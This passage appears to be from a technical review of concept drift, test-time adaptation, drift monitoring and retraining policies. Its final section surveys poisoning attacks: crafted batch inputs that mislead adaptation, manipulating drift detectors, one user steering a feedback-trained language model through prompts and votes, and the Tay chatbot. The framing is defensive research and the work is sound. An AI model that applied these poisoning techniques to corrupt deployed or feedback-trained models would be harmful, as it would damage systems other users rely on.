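The paper's headline improvement of 44.12% is the relative increase from 15.41% to 22.21%, or 6.8 points. The best of these models still misclassified nearly four out of five hard images. A vision transformer with adaptive resets reached 28.09%, the highest hard-level accuracy in the paper. Adaptation greatly improved on the starting accuracy of 1.27%, but few operators could use a classifier this unreliable. They would do better to stop relying on the model under such conditions and collect labels.

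Which layers are reset seems to matter at least as much as when. On one hard stream with ROID, the full method scored 21.36%. Replacing the trigger with a fixed schedule of 20,000 batches lowered this to 17.16%. Keeping the trigger but resetting the whole network gave 15.99%, while always resetting the last half of the layers gave 20.80%. Leaving out the recovery of important parameters lowered the score by only about a point.

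For ETA on the hard streams, the adaptive scheme's main advantage over RDumb was that a badly timed reset did much less harm. About 40% of RDumb's resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.6 points, and the model then took 214 batches to recover. A similar share of the adaptive scheme's resets, 38%, lowered accuracy, but by an average of 2.5 points, and recovery took 32 batches.

### When scheduled resets hurt and false alarms help

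Scheduled resets reduced ROID's accuracy on the easy and medium streams by 0.2 and 0.4 points. ROID was already stable there, so the resets mainly discarded useful learning. The loss was larger when the same four corruptions came back 20 times. ROID averaged 37.96% accuracy alone, 37.18% with scheduled resets and 41.56% with adaptive resets.

Lim and colleagues also made a version of CCC in which each stage lasts for a random time. On one hard stream from this version, scheduled resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.51% to 15.99%, while adaptive resets raised it to 21.56%. They conclude that a fixed schedule struggles with unpredictable changes. But ROID with scheduled resets was more accurate here than on the regular version of the stream, where it scored 14.03%. Scheduled resets lost their advantage because ROID without resets improved far more, from 9.63% to 16.51%. A single stream is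 also weak evidence about irregular timing in general.

False alarms were useful in their tests. A batch of 64 images can contain too many of one class by chance, which raises C and can trigger a reset even though the model is healthy. To identify these cases, they also measured C on a batch with evenly spread classes, where a high score must come from the model. Lowering the threshold caused more resets of healthy models but improved accuracy. Their explanation is that an unbalanced batch teaches the model to favour some classes, and a reset interrupts this before the bias builds up.

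Some of these resets will happen even if nothing is wrong. The moving average starts high and falls towards the usual level of C, so ordinary variation eventually pushes C above it and triggers a reset. The method therefore resets partly on a schedule, with intervals that vary.

By contrast, when Lim and colleagues delayed each reset until C exceeded its average by 0.01, ETA's accuracy on the repeating corruptions fell from 36.90% to 28.29%, well below the 35.88% it reached without resets. One reason is that the delay let more corrupted parameters into the stored averages, and the recovery step then brought them back.

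False alarms probably don't help when the detector triggers a blank start, because the operator then has to retrain on scarce labelled data. The resets here restore weights already in memory and need no labels.

An adaptive reset trigger can also be worse than resetting on a schedule. With ROID on one hard stream, resetting when confidence became extremely high lowered accuracy from 11.81% to 5.29%, while scheduled resets raised it to 14.06%. A rule based on distance from the training data reached 15.53% on the hard stream but lowered accuracy by almost four points on an easy one.

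Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, triggers resets with a simpler test. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the prediction entropy and declares drift if the current entropy is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. A second version does the same with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the current predicted probabilities are from a reference set. A full reset restores the original weights. A soft reset moves each parameter part of the way back:

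θ ← λθ₀ + (1 − λ)θ,

where θ₀ is the original value and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far it moves.

On the medium CCC streams, RDumb averaged 41.6%. Full resets averaged 44.2% when triggered by entropy and 43.8% when triggered by divergence. Soft resets barely improved on RDumb on average, although partial resets had worked well for Lim and colleagues. Most of the entropy version's improvement came on the fastest streams, where it gained 5.7 points, compared with 0.5 on the slowest. Mishra gives the overall gain as 2–3% in one place and 3–5% in another, but the results support only the lower range.

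If entropy were normally distributed, it would be more than 2.5 standard deviations from its mean about once in every 80 checks by chance. RDumb++ may therefore reset far more often than RDumb. Mishra doesn't report the number of resets or compare RDumb++ with other fixed intervals, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of detecting drift from that of resetting at a different rate. The test could also miss a slow collapse, because the running mean would fall along with the entropy.

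### Methods that try to avoid full resets

CoTTA (Wang et al., 2022) resets a few weights at a time. It keeps two copies of the network, a student and a teacher whose weights are a moving average of the student's. The student trains on the teacher's predictions as labels. When the original network has low confidence in its prediction for an image, the teacher averages its own predictions over altered copies of that image. After each update, every weight in the student has a small chance, typically 1%, of being reset to its original value.

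On a stream of 15 corruptions of small images, Tent had an average error of 20.7%. Using the teacher lowered this to 18.3%. Adding averaging over altered copies lowered it to 17.4%, and adding random restoration lowered it to 16.2%. Restoration helped most towards the end of the stream.

CoTTA nonetheless performed worse than the unadapted network on all three levels of CCC. In that test it restored 0.1% of the weights at each step, so each weight returned to its original value about once every 1,000 steps, the same rate as in RDumb. But CoTTA's network was never entirely free of earlier errors, because the restored weights were mixed with others that had been changing for much longer. CoTTA also updates every parameter, so errors can build up throughout the network.

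PeTTA, by Hoang and colleagues, adjusts the strength of adaptation instead. It tracks the average internal features of the images assigned to each class and measures how far these have moved from their original values. As they move further, PeTTA makes smaller updates and strengthens a penalty that pulls the model back. A second penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model. Over 20 passes through the corrupted ImageNet photos, PeTTA's average error was 60.5%, compared with 72.8% for RDumb and 82.0% without adaptation. PeTTA needs feature statistics from the original kind of data, and Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that penalties can't guarantee that errors will stop building up.

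The two research groups disagree about how PeTTA compares with RDumb on CCC. On what appear to be medium streams, Hoang and colleagues found average accuracies of 36% for PeTTA and 25% for RDumb (reported as errors of 64% and 75%). Lim and colleagues found accuracies of 22.6% for PeTTA and 39.4% for RDumb. Hoang and colleagues describe RDumb as resetting after every 1,000 images, or about 16 batches. If they ran it that way, it never had time to adapt, which may partly explain the disagreement. Press and colleagues reported 38.9% accuracy for RDumb, which is also higher than PeTTA's best result.

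ReservoirTTA (2025) keeps several adapted models for different conditions, much like the stored models for recurring drift described earlier. In the tests by Lim and colleagues, it scored 51.5% on the easy streams when combined with EATA, slightly more than any version with adaptive resets. On the hard streams, it scored only 1.2% with ETA, 7.6% with EATA and 13.7% with ROID. Its results with ETA and EATA are identical to the second decimal place on all nine medium streams, so one set is probably a copying error.

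### From corrupted photos to real deployments

Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificially corrupted photos. CCC's streams are long, but they reuse the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, so each photo appears about 150 times on average with different crops and corruptions. The hard level is also an unusual case, because few operators would keep using a model whose accuracy had fallen to 1.5%.

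Tests on images with natural differences show smaller gains. Wang and colleagues adapted a network that labels each part of a street scene, using 400 images each from fog, night, rain and snow, and repeated the sequence ten times. CoTTA's average score, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, was 58.6%, compared with 56.7% without adaptation. Tent's score at night fell from 40.2% in the first round to 29.8% in the last.

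In a test on clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches, Lim and colleagues found that ROID scored 46.2% alone, 46.0% with scheduled resets and 46.5% with adaptive ones, so the choice of reset rule made little difference. Adaptation itself was clearly worthwhile in this test, since the unadapted model scored only 32.5%.

Batch size is another limit. A device that has to respond to each image immediately may not have 64 of them to learn from. On an easy stream with batches of four, ROID scored 16.9%, or 25.6% with adaptive resets, while the network scores roughly 34% with no adaptation. With single images, all the methods were close to random guessing. The device could store images and update once it had enough, but its adaptation would then lag behind the changes.

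The operator also has to choose settings without labels. Lim and colleagues tuned theirs on 5% of one hard CCC stream, then used the same settings for that network on every dataset. This reuse is a fairly demanding test, but someone with a new kind of data would still need labelled examples to confirm that the settings work.

The most important limitation is that these benchmarks change P(X) but not P(Y|X). Fog, for example, alters how a dog looks in a photo, but the correct label is still "dog". As with detectors, unlabelled data can't reveal a change in P(Y|X) alone. If a fraud gang started making small gift-card purchases, a filter that had given such purchases a 90% probability of being genuine would raise that probability. Attackers also choose some of the inputs the model learns from.

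Collapse is harder to recognise in fraud data too. The CCC streams spread their images over 1,000 classes, so a healthy model's predictions are varied, whereas a healthy fraud filter labels almost every payment genuine. Lim and colleagues found that their trigger still worked when some classes dominated the stream for a time, but Mishra warns that entropy and divergence may be unreliable under severe imbalance. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, 94% of 64-payment batches contain no fraud, and in those batches a perfect filter makes the same decisions as one that has collapsed into labelling everything genuine.

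## Monitoring a model that is also updating itself

An operator can update a model continuously and also run a drift detector on its errors, so that staff hear about a change even if the model adapts to it. However, a model that adapts quickly may stop making excess errors before a detector that adds them up has counted enough to raise an alarm.

### How updates hide a change

The CUSUM detector described earlier has a threshold of 25 and a tolerance of 0.01. If a change raises the error rate by 0.5, each example adds 0.49 to the sum on average, so a model that isn't updated triggers an alarm after 25/0.49, or about 51 examples. But if a model updates itself and recovers within 40 examples, the sum reaches only about 40 × 0.49 = 19.6 and then declines, usually without triggering an alarm.

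*The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in an adaptive random forest of ten trees, each with its own ADWIN detector. The study recorded each tree replacement while a separate CUSUM detector monitored the whole forest's errors. It used artificial data in which the boundary between two classes moved by different amounts, raising the error rate by 2 to 50 percentage points.

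With a threshold of 25, the detector found none of the changes that raised the error rate by less than 11 points. It found 92% of changes near 33 points but only 4% of those at 50 points. Small changes caused too few errors, while the forest adapted to large ones so fast that the errors soon stopped. With a threshold of 50, the detector found fewer than 1% of changes of any size. With a threshold of 8, it reliably found changes above 15 points, but a threshold this low causes too many false alarms on noisy data.

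The researchers replayed the same streams with parts of the forest switched off to see which part of the adaptation reduced errors. Ordinary learning in the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction, and the first tree replacement for only 0.71%. Even so, replacing trees made the detector miss more changes. With a threshold of 50 and a 33-point rise, it found 49 of 100 changes when the researchers blocked all replacements, 18 when they allowed only the first, and none when the forest ran normally.

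The clearest result came from 1,080 artificial series of financial prices, each with one change. A Page-Hinkley test missed every change when it monitored the adaptive forest. It found 932 when it monitored a single Hoeffding tree, which keeps learning but has no detector to replace outdated parts. A detector related to DDM found none with the forest and 882 with the single tree.

In these experiments, each label arrives before the next prediction. Late labels should largely remove the blind spot, as long as the detector scores the predictions the model originally made. With a 30-day delay, a fraud filter's alarm will be late, but the detector will have at least a month of errors to add up. So the blind spot is mainly a problem where labels arrive quickly, as in forecasting.

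### When updates cause false alarms

Minato and colleagues found the opposite failure on data where the model often makes mistakes even without drift. On a stream of insect recordings with one real change, Page-Hinkley raised 86 alarms when it monitored the adaptive forest and 7 when it monitored the single tree. The forest's internal detectors sometimes react to noise by replacing a tree that still works. The new tree has learned from few examples, so it makes a burst of errors, which the external detector reports as drift. Adjusting the threshold never made more than a third of the alarms correct.

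The ratio of 86 to 7 comes from a single stream, so its exact value means little. The researchers also tested three versions of a bank-fraud dataset, but the changes in them barely affected the error rate, so these tests can't show whether fraud filters have a blind spot.

### Why detectors that compare windows do better

Because ADWIN compares averages, it doesn't need the errors to add up to a fixed total. By the earlier formula, after 4,000 examples without errors, ADWIN needs about 32 examples to detect a 50-point rise in the error rate, which is soon enough if the model takes 40 to recover. In the price series, ADWIN found 1,063 of the 1,080 changes in the adaptive forest.

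Smaller changes take much longer to detect. A 20-point rise needs about 210 examples by the same formula, and ADWIN could miss it if the model recovers sooner. Detection also depends on how often ADWIN runs its test, which is once every 32 examples by default in River, a widely used library for data streams. When the forest's internal detectors ran at every example and the external detector ran at every 32nd, the external detector missed more than half of the changes above 35 points. It missed fewer than 5% of changes above 30 points when both ran at every example.

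Another detector, KSWIN, compares two windows of errors with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. It detected every change in the price series, but the models in that test made no errors before the change. On streams where models normally made some errors, it raised 8 or 9 false alarms per 1,000 examples and detected only 71% of changes, compared with 89% for ADWIN and 93% for CUSUM.

### Remedies and what they cost

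An operator who wants to keep a CUSUM detector can simulate changes of the sizes that matter, record how high the sum rises each time, and set the threshold below nearly all of those peaks. Minato and colleagues got a threshold of about 22 for rises of 20 to 40 points, but any threshold low enough to catch rises below 12 points caused too many false alarms.

They also tried a forest without internal detectors, which they call non-adaptive. With this forest, Page-Hinkley found 913 of the 1,080 changes in the price series. But after the most severe shift in the boundary experiment, the non-adaptive forest was about 74.5% accurate, compared with 98.5% for the adaptive forest.

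It is a little surprising that this remedy works, since ordinary learning had removed most of the errors in the adaptive forest. The non-adaptive forest probably kept learning too, because a completely frozen one would have scored about 50%. The remedy may work because the adaptive forest's trees were younger. Internal false alarms replaced one about every 170 examples even without drift, and a young tree has less old data for new examples to outweigh.

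Another proposal, which the researchers haven't tested, is to let the external detector decide when the forest replaces trees. The system would also have to pause ordinary learning until the detector raises an alarm, because blocking replacements alone restored only 49 of 100 detections.

The value of this monitoring depends on who needs the alarm. If a model's error rate rises by 50 points and recovers within 40 examples, the model makes about 20 extra errors, so an operator who cares only about accuracy loses little by missing the rise. But a fraud investigator would want to know that a new gang has arrived, and an engineer would want to know if a software fault was the cause, because the model would then have adapted to corrupted data. The alarm would also help people who run models that use the same data but don't update themselves, since those models may still be failing.

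### Running a frozen model beside the live one

An operator can let the live model adapt quickly and still have lasting evidence of drift by also running a frozen reference model, an unchanged copy that receives the same inputs. The live model makes the decisions, and the detector monitors the copy's errors. In the earlier example, those errors would trigger an alarm after about 51 examples, even though the live model recovers after 40. The copy's loss of accuracy does no harm because nobody acts on its predictions. The main drawback is the extra computation.

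Comparing the two models also helps to find the cause of a problem.

| Frozen model's error | Live model's error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No harmful change |
| Higher | Steady | Drift that the updates have handled |
| Steady | Higher | Updates that have damaged the live model |
| Higher | Higher | Drift that the updates haven't handled, or corrupted data |

The frozen model eventually performs so badly that the alarm never stops, and the operator has to choose a new reference. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), a study of 3D printing, recalibrates its detector after every successful model update. Since few examples are available at that point, the detector's alarm limit is only approximate.

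*Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) compares a medical model's recent outputs with a reference distribution and updates the reference only when the comparison shows no drift, so that drifted data doesn't become the new standard. Slow drift could still get into the reference if each batch differs too little to raise an alarm. Keeping an older frozen model as well would help reveal this drift.

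An alarm from the frozen model shows that something has changed, but the live model may still be good enough. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) therefore recommends treating an alarm as a reason to check the model, not as proof that it needs replacing. In the 3D-printing study, however, validating a new model before using it delayed the replacement, which could increase errors and breaches of the process's limits.

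### Monitoring an adapting model without labels

Without labels, the operator can't count either model's errors. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful change to this case. It uses the model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability the model gives to its top class, to calculate a lower bound on the model's error rate.

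1. Before deployment, run the original model on about 1,000 labelled examples. Find the uncertainty threshold that best separates its wrong predictions from its right ones, and record the share of predictions that were uncertain but right.
2. After each update, run the adapted model on the same labelled examples and choose its threshold again.
3. Calculate the share of new inputs on which the adapted model has been uncertain, averaged since deployment.
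4. Subtract the share recorded in step 1. The result is the minimum error rate.
5. Raise an alarm if this minimum, after an allowance for chance, exceeds the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

For example, if 4% of the original predictions were uncertain but right, and the model is now uncertain on 30% of inputs, its error rate is at least 26%, before the allowance for chance. Step 2 is necessary because methods such as Tent raise the model's confidence, so a monitor with a fixed threshold would soon count too few predictions as uncertain.

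Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on four adaptation methods with a tolerance of 5 points. On photos with severe noise, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for every method. It also detected the loss of accuracy on the yearbook photos, and correctly raised no alarm on ordinary photos or on satellite images whose error rate rose only slightly. Treating uncertainty as if it were the error rate worked much less well, missing the harmful change in the yearbook photos for every method and raising a false alarm on ordinary photos for one.

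The monitor also detected a collapse. The researchers ran Tent with a very large step size until it assigned every image to the same class, and the alarm went off shortly afterwards. This is probably because the collapsed model gets nearly all the labelled examples wrong, so the threshold chosen in step 2 marks almost every prediction as uncertain, even if the model is very confident.

The minimum is valid only if any increase in uncertain but correct predictions is no larger than the share of confident mistakes. This condition held in nearly all the tests, but an operator can't check it without labels. The tests also allowed a 20% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is high for an alarm that takes a model out of service. The monitor has the same dilution problem as Podkopaev and Ramdas's test.

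For methods that adapt only a network's last layer, uncertainty was such a poor guide to which predictions were wrong that the alarm failed even under severe shifts. The distance between the network's internal features for an image and the typical features of the nearest class worked better. Neither measure would help much against fraud that looks like ordinary shopping, because the filter would misclassify it with high confidence.

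### Letting the evidence control the updates

A test for drift can also control how much the model changes. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) introduced POEM, a method that makes almost no updates while the model's uncertainty looks normal. Before deployment, POEM records the entropy of the model's predictions on ordinary unlabelled images. It then handles each new image as follows.

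1. Calculate u, the share of recorded entropies that are no higher than the new one. If nothing has changed, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply an imaginary gambler's stake by 1 + ε(u − 0.5). The bet ε is learned from earlier images. It stays near zero if u has averaged about 0.5, and becomes positive if u has been mostly high.
3. Calculate a target rank, ½εu² + (1 − ε/2)u, and adjust the normalisation layers to move the image's entropy towards the recorded entropy at that rank.

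If ε is 0, the target rank equals u and the model does not change. If ε is 1 and u is 0.8, the target rank is 0.72, so the update makes the prediction slightly more confident. POEM's updates shrink once the entropies resemble the recorded ones, unlike Tent's.

On ordinary photos, the squared changes to a convolutional network's parameters added up to 0.17 with POEM and 5.90 with Tent, while accuracy stayed near 80% with both. On severely corrupted photos, POEM raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 64.1% for the next-best method. The convolutional network's average accuracy rose from 31.4% to 38.9%, but its accuracy on snowy images fell from 40.3% to 21.6%. POEM therefore protects a model well on ordinary photos but can still lower its accuracy on some types of corrupted ones.

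POEM's updates also weaken the evidence of drift. On slightly brightened photos, the gambler's stake grew to 10²⁰⁰ without adaptation but levelled off when POEM adapted the model. Bar and colleagues waited for 100 examples before updating, which gave the test time to gather evidence. When the stake levels off, the entropies look normal again, but the predictions may still be wrong. POEM may also adapt unnecessarily if the mix of classes changes, as might happen in a fraud filter during the holidays.

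### Recalibrating, retraining or both

Some drift needs only a small correction. A lending model might still rank borrowers correctly but predict a 10% risk of default for a group in which 15% default. Recalibration corrects the probabilities without changing the ranking, and it takes much less work than retraining. Rahman and Tabassum used this distinction to design a graded response to drift, using the loan data described earlier. Each year, they measured how far the inputs had shifted from those of recent years.

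- After a small shift, do nothing.
- After a moderate shift, recalibrate if the predicted probabilities have become inaccurate.
- After a large shift, retrain, and also recalibrate if either the probabilities or the ranking has become poor.

They expected moderate shifts to distort mainly the probabilities and severe ones to damage the ranking. But the rule retrains the model after any large shift, even if the ranking is still good. It also does nothing after a small shift, even if the model is failing, so it would ignore a change confined to P(Y|X). An operator could avoid both problems by recalibrating when the probabilities fail and retraining when the ranking fails, regardless of how much the inputs have shifted.

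The table gives averages over nine years. Each retraining costs 5 units and each recalibration costs 1. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and actual default rates.

| Policy | AUC | Calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Graded response | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |

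The graded response achieved about 60% of the AUC gain from yearly retraining at roughly a quarter of the cost. Rahman and Tabassum report that it used one retraining and two recalibrations, which would cost 7 units, so the reported total of 12 may include the initial training. Its AUC and calibration changed slightly less from year to year than with yearly retraining (0.029 against 0.031), but with only nine years of data the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Rahman and Tabassum also chose the thresholds using those nine years, so a new deployment would probably do less well.

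Other schemes combine small updates with occasional retraining. *Handling Concept Drift for Predictions in Business Process Mining* (2020) notes that small updates can't keep up with sudden drift, and describes combining them with full retraining after an alarm. In *Switching Scheme*, Baier, Kellner and colleagues (2020) used New York taxi demand to test a combination of updating and retraining, which predicted better than all the other strategies they tried.

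*Dually Hierarchical Drift Adaptation for Online Configuration Performance Learning* (Xiang, Gong and Chen, 2025) describes a more detailed version that predicts how a program's settings affect its speed. The method divides the data into groups and gives each group its own model. If new data substantially changes the best way to divide the data, it retrains every model. If ADWIN detects a change in one group, it discards that group's outdated examples and retrains only that model. Otherwise, it makes small updates and fully retrains each model at regular intervals.

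This method was the most accurate on six of the eight software systems tested, and its updates took seconds. Because the regular retraining doesn't depend on an alarm, it should also limit the harm if small updates keep ADWIN from detecting a change.

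## Protecting updates and alarms from manipulation

The methods described so far do not check whether new data has been manipulated. Anyone who can send payments to a fraud filter or images to a classifier can try to exploit this, and their options depend on how the system responds to drift.

With continuous adaptation, anyone who supplies inputs has some influence over the parameters. Using that influence to damage the model is called poisoning. With detect-and-reset, an adversary can also target the drift detector, by trying to provoke unnecessary resets or by changing behaviour too slowly to set off an alarm. An adversary can't provoke a scheduled reset but can still poison the data used for retraining.

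A fraud filter should learn from a gang's new trick, but attackers poison data to teach it something false, such as that a certain kind of fraud is legitimate. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, treats poisoned data, drift and the data supply chain as the three main data risks for AI systems.

### Poisoned inputs in test-time adaptation

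Test-time adaptation is especially vulnerable because it has no labels to check misleading inputs against. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration, in which an attacker tries to make the model give another user's image a particular wrong label. The attacker knows the model's current weights, can see the other users' images in a batch and can add a few images to it, but can't alter anyone else's image or the training data.

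In tests with batches of 200 images, an attacker who controlled 5% of the batch succeeded at least 92.8% of the time against all six adaptation methods on corrupted ImageNet photos. On smaller images with ten classes, the attacker succeeded only 23–26% of the time with 5% of the batch, but 83–93% of the time with 20%. Another version of the attack tried to spoil the predictions for all the other users, and with 10% of the batch it raised Tent's error on their ImageNet photos from 45% to 75%.

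The attack mainly exploited normalisation. The normalisation statistics come from the whole batch, so a few crafted images can change how the network processes the rest. The method that only recomputes these statistics was the easiest to attack, with a success rate of 99.5%. That method carries nothing over from one batch to the next, so resetting the weights can't protect it.

Wu and colleagues reduced the risk by mixing the batch's statistics with those from training. They could give the training statistics 60% of the weight before accuracy on corrupted photos began to fall. When they also used only training statistics in some of the later layers, an attacker with 20 images in the batch succeeded about half as often. An attacker with more images could still often succeed.

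### Attackers with less access

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that such assumptions overstate the danger, because a cloud service doesn't normally show users its current weights or one another's images. Their attacker knows only the original weights, which are often public, and the model's answers to the attacker's own images. The hostile images arrive in batches between those of ordinary users, so they can do damage only through lasting changes to the model.

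The table shows the percentage of ordinary users' images that each method misclassified, before and after the most damaging attack tested. The images were small, heavily corrupted and from ten classes. SAR is another variant of Tent designed to be more stable.

| Method | 10% of data hostile | 50% of data hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 20.7 → 39.2 | 19.7 → 73.9 |
| EATA | 18.0 → 22.2 | 18.0 → 45.2 |
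| SAR | 19.0 → 19.9 | 18.9 → 26.8 |
| CoTTA | not tested | 16.5 → 18.3 |
| ROID | not tested | 16.4 → 19.1 |

Half the data is a lot for a realistic attacker to control, so the 10% column is probably closer to what most operators would face. Without adaptation, the network misclassified 43.8% of the images, so Tent was still worth using when 10% of the data was hostile, but not when half of it was. On corrupted ImageNet photos, Tent had a lower error rate than the unadapted network even with half the data hostile (78.0% against 82.1%), but this reflects the unadapted network's poor performance more than Tent's safety.

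When Su and colleagues adapted Wu and colleagues' attack to these rules, it raised Tent's error on the small images from 19.7% to only 26.0%, even when half the data was hostile. Much of the original attack's strength therefore seems to have come from its access. But separate batches also remove the shared normalisation that the attack mainly exploited, so this result is little reassurance for a service that mixes different users' images in one batch. Such a service could process each user's images separately, but few users send enough images at once for adaptation to work well.

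Su and colleagues also tested defences on a simple method like Tent, with half the data hostile. Ignoring uncertain predictions cut the error from 73.9% to 35.9%. Adding training for consistent predictions on altered copies of each image cut it to 20.1%, and then adding a slowly changing average of the model's weights cut it to 19.8%, about the same as with no attack. Under a second attack, which aimed for confident mistakes, the error was 46.2% with the first defence alone and 20.2% with all three. Neither attack seems to have been designed to beat the full combination, so these results are probably optimistic.

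The weight average moved 0.1% of the way towards the current weights at each update, so it needed about 690 updates to reflect half of a lasting change. Restoring a random 1% of the weights at each step, as CoTTA does, helped on its own but gave no further benefit when combined with the other three defences.

Monitoring average error can also miss an attack. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes one that affects only inputs carrying a particular trigger, while the model's other predictions look normal. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the threat to federated systems, where many clients adapt models to their own data.

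### Learning from users' feedback

Labels offer less protection if the users supply them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that one ordinary user could change a feedback-trained language model for everybody, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. They got models to adopt invented facts, write less secure code and produce false financial news. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops guarantees against attackers who adjust their data as a model learns. It tests them on a reward model, which learns from human ratings to score a language model's answers.

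People often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an early case of poisoning. Microsoft launched it on Twitter in March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24, and took it offline after it posted racist and other offensive messages. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), some users made a "coordinated attack" within the first 24 hours that exploited a "vulnerability" in Tay.

Microsoft intended Tay to improve through use, as its apology says. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Tay's website as promising that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay first parroted users and later generated offensive posts of its own.

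But Microsoft's apology doesn't identify the vulnerability or explain how Tay learned. Users' messages may have changed Tay's parameters, or Tay may have stored the messages and reused them in replies, or simply repeated them on request. Only the first would count as poisoning a continuously updated model in the sense used here. Tay shows that a public system can go badly wrong within a day, but it isn't good evidence about any particular update method.

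### Misleading a drift detector

In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) distinguish two kinds of attack on a system that detects drift. Isolated bad examples don't usually cause a false alarm, but they can slow the model's recovery from real drift. A coherent group of bad examples can look like a new pattern and set off the alarm.

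An alarm provoked by an adversary can do more harm than an accidental one, because the adversary may have supplied the recent examples used to train the replacement model. In the earlier worked example, a needless restart did little harm because the new model learned from good data. An operator can block further resets for a while after each one, but the system will then respond late to any real drift in that period.

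Korycki and Krawczyk's detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data and reports drift when the trend in its reconstruction errors changes. To resist poisoning, it gives less weight to extreme examples and ignores features that look corrupted. In tests on 12 streams, the classifier stayed more accurate with this detector than with five standard ones. They report that when they inserted up to 100 groups of 250 artificial examples, the standard detectors eventually did worse than random guessing. The effect is surprisingly large because the inserted examples made up at most 2.5% of any stream.

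The attacks were synthetic, and the isolated bad examples were made by giving randomly chosen examples random wrong labels. The detector also relies on hostile data being a small, intermittent part of the stream while real drift keeps growing. A patient adversary's data might not fit this pattern, and some real drift doesn't either. For example, a new fraud trick might account for a few payments in 100,000, and a detector built to discount small, odd groups could miss it.

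Slow changes are difficult for any detector. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) showed that common detection schemes can miss certain patterns of real drift, and not just because of noise or small samples. An operator can at least estimate how much harm could go unnoticed. The fraud filter's CUSUM detector, set up earlier, had an allowance of 0.0007, so it would probably never report a sustained increase in the error rate just below that. For a shop with a million payments a month and a cost of €10 per error, the undetected loss could reach €7,000 a month. A lower allowance would reduce this loss but cause more false alarms.

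A detector can also make an attack harder. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied systems in which a classifier labels files as malware or harmless and a drift detector picks out the 500 most unusual files in a month for analysts to inspect. To succeed, altered malware has to fool the classifier and stay out of those 500.

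Larger alterations fooled the classifier more often, with success on one dataset rising from about 78% to between 96% and 100%. But they could also trigger CADE, a detector that measures how far a file is from typical examples, so overall success sometimes fell. This effect was weaker with Transcendent, which relies on a file's distance from the boundary between the two classes, so a strange file can still count as normal if it is far from that boundary. The most useful detector therefore probably measures something the classifier doesn't. The protection takes a lot of staff time, since 500 files were 8% of the month's total in one dataset and 12% in the other.

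In the same study, adding more poisoned examples to the training data sometimes made attacks less successful. On the dataset above, the largest alterations fooled the classifier 96–100% of the time even without poisoning, so those results aren't evidence that retraining on poisoned data made the classifier worse.

### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to make smaller updates, but this mostly delays the manipulation. Suppose an adversary controls 5% of the labelled examples in the toy model that tracks the share of fraudulent payments, and always supplies the same false value. The estimate ends up 5% of the way from the honest value to the false one, whatever the step size. At a step size of 0.01, half of that shift happens within 69 examples, and at 0.001 it takes 693. The smaller step gives staff ten times as long to notice, but the model also takes ten times as long to follow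 real drift.

Limiting each source's influence reduces the eventual damage. If no source has more than 1% of the total training weight, a single hostile source can move the toy estimate only 1% of the way. An adversary with many accounts can get around a per-account limit, so the limit should apply to something harder to duplicate, such as a verified identity. The limit also slows learning when real drift starts in one place. If a new trick first appears among one partner's customers, those early examples will get too little weight.

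*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) gives a guarantee for one method of adjusting language models to users' preferences. An attacker must control roughly √s preferences per round to have a significant effect, where s is the number of users and another factor in the formula is left out. That is 100 preferences with 10,000 users and 1,000 with a million, so the number needed rises as the service grows but falls from 1% to 0.1% as a share of users.

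Another option is to hold new data back while staff check where it came from. With weekly retraining and the label and release delays used earlier, the newest training data is 38.5 days old on average, and a 14-day hold would raise this to 52.5 days. The filter that loses a point a month would score about half a point lower with the hold. The drop could be close to zero if staff do the checks during the 30-day wait for labels. For a car adapting to fog, even an hour's hold could make the update too late to help.

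Operators can also test every update on trusted examples that they never use for training and whose source and labels they control. With 1,000 examples and an error rate near 10%, chance moves the measured rate by about a point. If poisoning raises the error rate by 0.2 points a week, no single update will look bad, but after 26 weeks the rate will have risen by 5.2 points. Only a comparison with a fixed older version would reveal the rise. Operators also need to replace the trusted examples regularly, because after real drift an old set would count correct new answers as errors. Even a current set will miss an attack that affects only inputs containing a trigger, unless some of its examples contain that trigger.

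### Resetting to a clean state

If poisoned data has changed the model, the operator can restore a saved copy, but the most recent approved copy may also be affected. Suppose hostile examples enter a filter's training data from 1 March, the team discovers this on 20 March, and it has copies saved on 28 February, 7 March and 14 March. The two March copies have already learned from hostile data, though they may have passed every test at the time.

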